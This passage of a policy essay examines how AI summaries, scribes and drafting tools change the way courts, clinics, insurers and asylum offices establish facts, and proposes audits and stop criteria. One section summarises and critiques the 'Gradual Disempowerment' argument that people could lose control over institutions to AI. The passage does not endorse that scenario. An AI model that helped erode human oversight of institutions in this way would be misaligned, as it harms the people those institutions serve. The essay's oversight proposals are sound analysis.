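Other parts of the comparison are weaker. MiDAS made accusations automatically, whereas most AI systems in clinics, courts and benefits offices draft or flag something for a person to review. Robodebt's fixed rules also made it easier to challenge once someone exposed the method, because the same unlawful averaging affected hundreds of thousands of people. A language model might invent a drinking problem for one patient and omit an allergy for the next. Nobody could identify both mistakes from a single ruling,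 and an agency would have to review the original conversations to find them.

### The presumption that computers work correctly

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. From the 1980s until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required the side relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999 after the Law Commission argued that it was impractical. The Post Office therefore didn't have to prove that Horizon worked before using its figures as evidence.

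A defendant can challenge the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she is unlikely to find the evidence without access to the computer system. For example, a subpostmaster would have needed error logs that Fujitsu held.

The government's main objection to abolishing the presumption is that trials could take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and speed camera was working. A minister, whom Baroness Kidron later quoted in Hansard, argued that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence. Kidron replied that evidence so common shouldn't be beyond challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, who also supports reform, said that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function.

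The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it in the Victims and Courts Bill. Under her amendment, recorded in Hansard, a court could accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most routine evidence would have been admitted without extra proof. The minister preferred to deal with the problem through court procedure rules, and Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

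The draft rule amendments described in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) are narrower and are meant to help people comply with existing law on hearsay and computer evidence. Under one provision of that law, if a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the side using the statement must prove that the information was accurate. The committee approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had pressed for reform, but warned of severe consequences if every case required proof that the computer worked.

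That draft doesn't appear to have become law. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October 2026, leave the hearsay rules unchanged, and the presumption still applies.

Even well-drafted evidence rules couldn't have prevented everything that went wrong with Horizon. The ministry cautioned that new rules wouldn't stop an organisation from deliberately withholding what it knows, Legal Cheek reports. Courts also depend on fallible software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions the cover-up of a bug in the English courts service that made evidence disappear or appear lost.

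The presumption suits language models particularly badly because a model, unlike a calculator, can produce a false diagnosis while working exactly as its developers built it. Proof that the software was running normally would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the patient drinks. A court would generally treat a note signed by a doctor as the doctor's statement, so the presumption matters more for output that nobody adopts, such as an automatic transcript.

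English police may soon produce much more AI-written material. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announces a pilot of tools that summarise digital evidence, intended for use in all forces in 2027. An average fraud case contains more than four million documents. If a summary leaves out a message that supports the defence, the defendant's lawyer may have to know it exists before she can ask for it.

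## How small adoptions change what institutions treat as fact

An office can change how it establishes facts without anyone deciding that it should. It buys a tool that summarises interviews, then raises its daily target because each file takes less time. A few years later, its newest staff have never worked from a full transcript. Each step looks clerical, so it rarely gets the scrutiny that a new rule would.

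Six changes of this kind could build on one another. Some are documented, meaning someone has measured them in working institutions. Others are plausible, meaning there is evidence for the mechanism but not for its effect on an institution. The rest are speculative.

### The summary becomes the file

Because a summary is shorter than its source, a caseworker often reads it first, and her supervisor, who has even less time, may read nothing else. If the supervisor checks decisions only against the summary, the caseworker gets no credit for reading a 50-page transcript. The office can come to treat the summary as the facts of the case and leave the transcript unread.

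In medicine, one documented part of this change is that the source often no longer exists. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) warns that some AI tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits how well healthcare providers can check the tools' accuracy.

The change is plausible in public agencies. The Home Office keeps its asylum transcripts and tells caseworkers to read them, but it hasn't shown how closely they read them. An auditor could look for errors that pass from a summary into a decision. If an applicant said the police arrested her in May, but the summary and the refusal letter both say March, the caseworker probably took the date from the summary.

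### Saved time becomes a higher target

Suppose a caseworker takes 60 minutes to review an interview, and an AI summary cuts this by 23 minutes, the average saving in the Home Office's pilot. In eight hours she could review eight interviews without the summary and almost 13 with it. Her manager then raises her daily target from eight interviews to 12.

| | Without AI | With AI, same target | With AI, higher target |
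|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews a day | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Minutes available for each | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Interviews she has time to review in the old way | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The last figure assumes she spends 37 minutes on each of the other 11 interviews. The office may still require her to read every transcript in full, but the target makes that almost impossible. If she follows the rule anyway, she finishes eight interviews and appears to be a third below target.

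This change is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that employers have raised targets because of AI summaries or scribes. The closest evidence is the number of patients doctors see. Physicians who adopted a scribe saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8%, according to the University of California, San Francisco. Futurism's *AI Is Causing Healthcare Costs to Surge* reports a larger figure, 22%, for clinicians with scribes at one health system, FMOL Health, but those clinicians may have been busier to begin with. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, some clinicians said that AI hadn't made it easier to see more patients.

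A rough calculation suggests that extra visits take up only part of the time scribes save. The UCSF figures imply about 29 visits a week, and GAO cites a study in which scribes saved two minutes per appointment, which would free up almost an hour a week. If a visit takes 20 minutes, 0.80 more visits a week would use 16 minutes of that time. The visit figures and the time savings come from different studies, and a hospital could still raise its targets later.

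### More filings, and more software to read them

When documents become easier to write, people may send more of them. Worledge and colleagues report that debt collection cases are rising in Los Angeles and across California, and they expect debt buyers' use of AI could push the number higher. AI's part in the rise so far is undocumented. By the Stanford estimate, over a third of recent complaints in one Californian county show signs of AI help, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of those lawsuits people would have filed anyway.

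A court that adopts AI to manage its caseload may lose the time it saves if requests rise. In the default-judgment experiment, reviewers using the assistant took 25.9% less time. If court staff achieved the same saving, a 35% rise in requests would use all of it (1 ÷ 0.741 = 1.35). For the Los Angeles court, that would mean about 40,500 requests a year instead of 30,000. Its staff would be as busy as before, and without the assistant they would have three minutes per case instead of four.

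Judges have started to complain about the volume of filings. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a Florida appeals court, which wrote in September 2026 that "busy courts can drown in a flood of filings that are difficult to navigate". The judges were criticising a family lawyer's filings, which she denies writing with AI. Their opinion is evidence of how the problem looks to a busy court, but it gives no figure for the number of AI-written filings.

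Many treatments in American health insurance need the insurer's approval in advance, and both healthcare providers and insurers have begun to automate this process. In *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, reports on a private workshop it held in January. Hospitals and clinics use AI to argue that a treatment is necessary, fill in the request and write an appeal if the insurer refuses. Insurers use it to sort requests and support decisions, but this is not evidence that AI denies treatment by itself. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request.

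Such exchanges can cost more in total even when each round costs less. PHTI puts the cost of one round at $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the provider, or about $70 in total. If AI halved that to $35 but a request took three rounds instead of one, the total would rise to $105. PHTI has found no evidence so far that AI has lowered the average cost per claim once software costs are included.

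More appeals could still help patients. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people, patients or their doctors appeal only 12% of denials, but 82% of those appeals succeed. Out of 1,000 denials, that means 120 appeals and about 98 reversals. If easier drafting tripled the appeals to 360 and only half of the extra ones succeeded, another 120 patients would get approval, a benefit an insurer would miss if it counted only the extra paperwork.

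Automation can also reduce the number of exchanges if both sides see the requirements before the doctor submits anything. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, the pharmacy benefit company Optum Rx reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own results, and the pilot covered a narrow use.

The full cycle, in which AI raises volume and the extra volume forces institutions to adopt more AI, is plausible. Insurance participants say they have seen it, but they spoke anonymously and PHTI gives no counts. The evidence from courts is weaker.

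### Notes shift towards what insurers pay for

American doctors often earn more for a visit when their notes show that it was complicated. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays an insurance plan more for members with certain recorded diagnoses. In either case, a more detailed note can bring in more money without any change in treatment.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, collect early figures from health systems and describe how vendors have moved from marketing scribes as a way to save doctors' time to marketing them as a way to increase revenue. The table adds the UCSF study, with percentages from *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Relative value units (RVUs) are the American measure of how much work a service involves.

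| Where | What changed with a scribe | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside Health, Virginia | 11% more RVUs and 14% more diagnoses of the kind that raise Medicare Advantage payments | The health system and its vendor, Abridge |
| Texas Oncology | From 3.0 to 4.1 recorded diagnoses per visit | A 2024 study |
| Physicians in the UCSF study | 5.8% more RVUs and 2.8% more visits a week | University researchers |

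The UCSF result is the most useful because the researchers compared doctors who adopted a scribe with doctors who didn't. RVUs per visit rose by about 2.9% (1.058 ÷ 1.028), so roughly half of the increase in total RVUs came from seeing more patients. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rest came from extra services or fuller notes. Insurers didn't reject more of these doctors' claims.

The gains in individual success stories are larger. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, mentions a health system with $1,004 more revenue per provider each month. The UCSF researchers estimated about $254 a month ($3,044 a year). They used Medicare's prices, which are usually lower than private insurers', and this may explain some of the difference, but health systems with disappointing results also have less reason to publicise them.

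Insurers' strongest evidence concerns hospital software that searches charts for conditions to add to a claim. According to Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates that more intensive hospital coding cost its companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Hospitals classified about 55,000 additional cases as complex and received roughly $11,800 more for each. Where coding grew fastest, hospitals classified more bowel operations as complex, but patients did not need intensive care, transfusions or repeat operations more often than before. If the patients had become sicker, at least one of these would probably have increased.

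The American Hospital Association replies that patients are older and sicker and that AI has made coding more accurate. Doctors and health systems similarly argue that the old records were wrong and that AI scribes produce better ones. At Riverside, doctors used to write notes from memory and leave out conditions they had discussed, according to Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* adds that some doctors may have billed too little for fear of breaking the law against false claims.

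Both explanations are probably right for some patients. Futurism describes software that asks a doctor whether to add a urinary infection that came up during the visit. The prompt improves the record if the doctor treated the infection and forgot to list it, but accepting the prompt creates a false diagnosis if she mentioned the infection only to rule it out. No one can tell these cases apart from a billing total, but someone could by comparing the recording with the signed note, as Dai and colleagues recommend.

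Long-term trends are harder to interpret. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found a shift towards more expensive visit codes at six health systems between 2018 and 2024. But complex visits had been increasing for a decade, partly because the population is ageing, and American visit-coding rules changed in 2021. Notes written with a scribe also aren't always longer. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, they were about 690 characters shorter.

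A rise in billing after adoption is therefore documented, but how much of it reflects better records is still disputed. Trang (2026) reports that insurers, investors and health systems at the PHTI workshop privately agreed that scribes increase coding intensity. GAO still considers the overall effect on health spending uncertain, which is reasonable because insurers can respond by paying less. In October 2025, for example, Cigna began reducing many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly supported them.

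Insurers' rate cuts can push reluctant clinics to adopt AI scribes. Suppose scribes raise billing by 5% at most clinics, and an insurer responds by lowering everyone's rates by 5%. A small clinic that still writes its own notes loses 5% without having had the increase. It then has a financial reason to buy a scribe, even if its doctors were content to write their own notes.

Researchers and health officials also use the diagnosis codes used for payment to estimate how sick people are. At Texas Oncology, recorded diagnoses per visit rose by 37% after it began using the AI scribe. Someone who didn't know about the scribe could conclude that patients had become much sicker.

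### Losing the ability to work without the system

An office can become dependent on AI because it has fewer staff, even if nobody forgets how to do the work. In the earlier example, an office with 160 interviews a day needs 20 caseworkers if each reviews eight without the tool, but only 14 if each reviews 12 with it, so it doesn't replace the next six people who leave. If the tool then fails, or the office finds a serious fault and wants to stop using it, the remaining 14 can review only 112 interviews a day, leaving 48 unreviewed.

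The skills may also disappear. A trainee who reads whole interviews learns which ordinary remarks matter, such as a question about a brother's political party. If she always starts from a summary, she may never learn to notice what it left out. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that automation can erode an agency's expertise and make its choice of system increasingly expensive to reverse. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure any loss of skill. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the long-term cognitive effects of AI scribes among the topics that need research.

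Institutions could therefore plausibly come to depend on AI if they employ fewer staff. The idea that staff lose skill when AI drafts their records is still speculative, and some could even improve if a tool regularly points out issues they would have missed.

Software can also make legal rules harder to change. Worledge and colleagues cite this concern about courts and call it an open problem for their own assistant. Some Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay in debt cases, which would take longer to check by hand. An assistant could save them enough time to adopt it, but someone would then have to rewrite and retest the software's instructions.

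The law students' original audit took roughly 132 hours (188 cases with three 14-minute reviews each), and retesting one requirement would take less. A large court with a university partner can manage that, but a small county that bought a finished product might have to wait for its vendor. This kind of lock-in is plausible and probably worst for small institutions.

An update can also change a rule by accident. If a new version of a benefits checker started treating irregular wages as suspicious, more applicants would have to send extra documents, even though the written policy was the same. Caputo proposes a legal trigger that would require an agency to follow new procedures when an update in effect amends the rule the system applies.

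### Today's records become tomorrow's test

Developers often use an institution's past records to build or test a new system, which can preserve old mistakes. The court had granted judgment in every case in the Los Angeles audit. If the researchers had treated those decisions as correct, a program that approved every request would have scored 100%, even though some of the judgments were faulty. Worledge and colleagues avoided this by testing their assistant against the law students' findings instead.

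The same problem could arise with AI-drafted notes. Suppose a clinic's first AI scribe tends to leave out medicines that patients have stopped taking, and doctors often miss the omissions when they sign the notes. The clinic later tests a second scribe by comparing its drafts with those signed notes. When the second scribe correctly records that a patient has stopped her blood thinner, the comparison counts this as an error because the signed note doesn't mention it. If the clinic has deleted the recordings, nobody can show that the second scribe was right.

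This change is speculative for AI-written records in courts, clinics and agencies. The Los Angeles example shows how a test can reward past mistakes, but people, not AI, made those mistakes. The risk will grow as AI-drafted records accumulate, unless institutions keep some records that people have checked against the source.

### The Gradual Disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. In their view, institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people to function. A government depends on taxpayers and officials, who can object or refuse to cooperate. If machines do the same work better or more cheaply, the government no longer needs that cooperation,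 and an institution that holds back from using them may lose to competitors.

In a benefits office, the caseworkers who apply a harsh rule also see how it affects people. They can warn a manager, look for an exception or speak to a journalist. An office that handles most cases with software has fewer employees who could do this. It could become faster and more consistent while paying less attention to the people it serves.

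Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people also organise, debate what a technology means and demand new rules, and that this resistance can slow or reverse a trend. He accuses their paper of technological determinism, the view that technology largely drives social change by itself. He borrows a historian's comparison in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

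The billing dispute supports Jedlička's point, because insurers noticed the rising claims and began to cut payments. But insurers have the data, the staff and a financial reason to object, while an asylum applicant can't object to a summary she never sees. The Australian government abandoned the Robodebt method under legal pressure, but only after years of raising unlawful debts. Resistance is therefore most likely to work when those who lose out can see the harm and afford to fight it.

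AI might also give people more power over institutions, a possibility raised by the title of *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper. For example, a patient who couldn't have written an insurance appeal before may now use AI to write one and get her treatment.

The evidence from record-keeping gives little support to the paper's larger conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues write about AI that outcompetes people in almost every role, but most systems in clinics, courts and agencies still draft documents for a person who makes the decision. The smaller changes in record-keeping matter even if the larger prediction is wrong. For example, a benefits office can come to rely on faulty files while elected politicians still fully control it.

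### Have institutions coped with this before?

Offices have adopted typewriters, standard templates and databases, and few people would want to go back. Caputo describes how American government adapted to the railways and the telegraph, then to statistics, and later to computers and complex science. Each time, lawmakers and courts found new procedures for supervising officials. He thinks AI could make supervision easier, because a judge or a member of the public could use it to ask questions about a file that nobody has time to read.

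That history also shows that adapting can take a lot of time and work. The procedures accumulated until they were themselves hard to understand. Caputo cites a recent change to a single number in the US standard for fine-particle air pollution, which took three years and a 200-page explanation and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. Institutions can also adopt a technology widely without solving its problems, as the errors in copied hospital notes show.

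Readers can't learn what to discount in an AI summary, because the language model selects and rewrites the facts afresh for each file. The older tools didn't create this problem. A typewriter doesn't affect which facts a clerk includes, and a template adds the same text every time, so readers can learn to discount it.

The better argument for adoption is that AI may expose errors that institutions have tolerated for years. The Los Angeles court had been granting faulty default judgments long before a project to build it an AI assistant led to an audit of its decisions. People did the audit, so the court could have found the errors without buying any software. But cheap automated checks could make it practical to look for such errors in every case. An institution should find out how accurate its records are before it rejects AI to protect them.

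### A survey on control

Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in the UK react to AI in government. The 1,198 people in the final sample read short descriptions of how officials handle tax, welfare and bail. Some descriptions involved only human officials, and others presented the benefits of AI. The rest presented the same benefits but added a problem: the government had become dependent on AI, decisions were hard to challenge, or it was hard to see how decisions were made.

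Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased people's feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When the description mentioned dependence, that feeling averaged 5.43, compared with 4.14 with human officials, and the share of people above the scale's midpoint rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. In the three versions with an added problem, between 65.6% and 70.5% of people wanted the government to use less AI.

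Participants were reacting to a paragraph that told them governments were becoming dependent on AI, so these results don't show that this is happening. Almost half also felt a lack of control even when people did all the work. The result for the purely positive description is more informative, because that description mentioned no risk and still made people feel less in control. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early efficiency wins support and the drawbacks appear only after AI use has spread. An agency that surveys people soon after a launch could easily mistake their approval for lasting support.

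### How to notice the change in time

An agency can't tell how AI has changed its work unless it measures that work before adoption. It should record the share of decisions with errors, how many appeals succeed, how long people wait and how often staff demand more documents. A clinic could also record the number of diagnoses per visit and whether patients received treatment for them. Some teams should start using the tool later than others, so the agency can distinguish the tool's effect from a change in caseload.

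Speed alone will usually make a new tool look successful. Other measures can reveal the six changes early:

| Possible change | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Summaries replace sources | Decisions repeat mistakes that appear only in the summaries |
| Targets rise | Staff finish more files but spend less time on the original documents |
| Volume grows | Each dispute takes more documents or exchanges, without more accurate outcomes |
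| Notes follow payment | Diagnoses increase but treatment doesn't |
| Staff become dependent | People do worse without the tool than they did before adoption |
| AI records become the standard | Developers test new systems against notes that nobody has checked with the source |

The agency should also keep handling a random sample of cases from the original documents, without AI. Suppose an office has 2,000 interviews a month and sets aside 100 of them. Those 100 take an extra 23 minutes each, or about 38 hours of staff time, while the summaries save about 728 hours on the rest. An auditor then checks the decisions in those 100 cases and in 100 AI-assisted cases against the full transcripts, which takes another 200 hours at an hour per case.

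After seven months, the office would have about 700 cases in each group. If 10% of decisions contain errors without AI and 15% do with it, the office would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sampling and auditing would use about a third of the time saved. A larger office would need about the same number of cases, so this work would use a smaller share of that office's time savings.

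This sample also keeps all caseworkers practising on full transcripts, if they take turns with it. It gives the office records that AI didn't influence, which it can use to test the next system. The cases have to be chosen at random, because an office that puts only its hardest cases in the sample will make the AI look better than it is.

Finally, the agency should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, because managers will find it much harder to agree on a limit once the agency has spent the money and reduced its staff. The agency could suspend the tool if the error rate is five percentage points higher with AI than without it, or immediately if summaries repeatedly leave out a ground for asylum. It should name the person who makes that decision and repeat the tests after every major update.

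The contract has to allow the agency to leave and take its data. Dai and colleagues advise health systems to avoid dependence on one vendor and to include a right to recover money if insurers' cuts cancel out the gains. The agency also needs enough trained people to do the work by hand, which it could check once a year by turning the tool off for a week. If the office in the earlier example still needs 20 caseworkers to manage without AI and has only 14, it will have to rehire before it can safely withdraw the tool.
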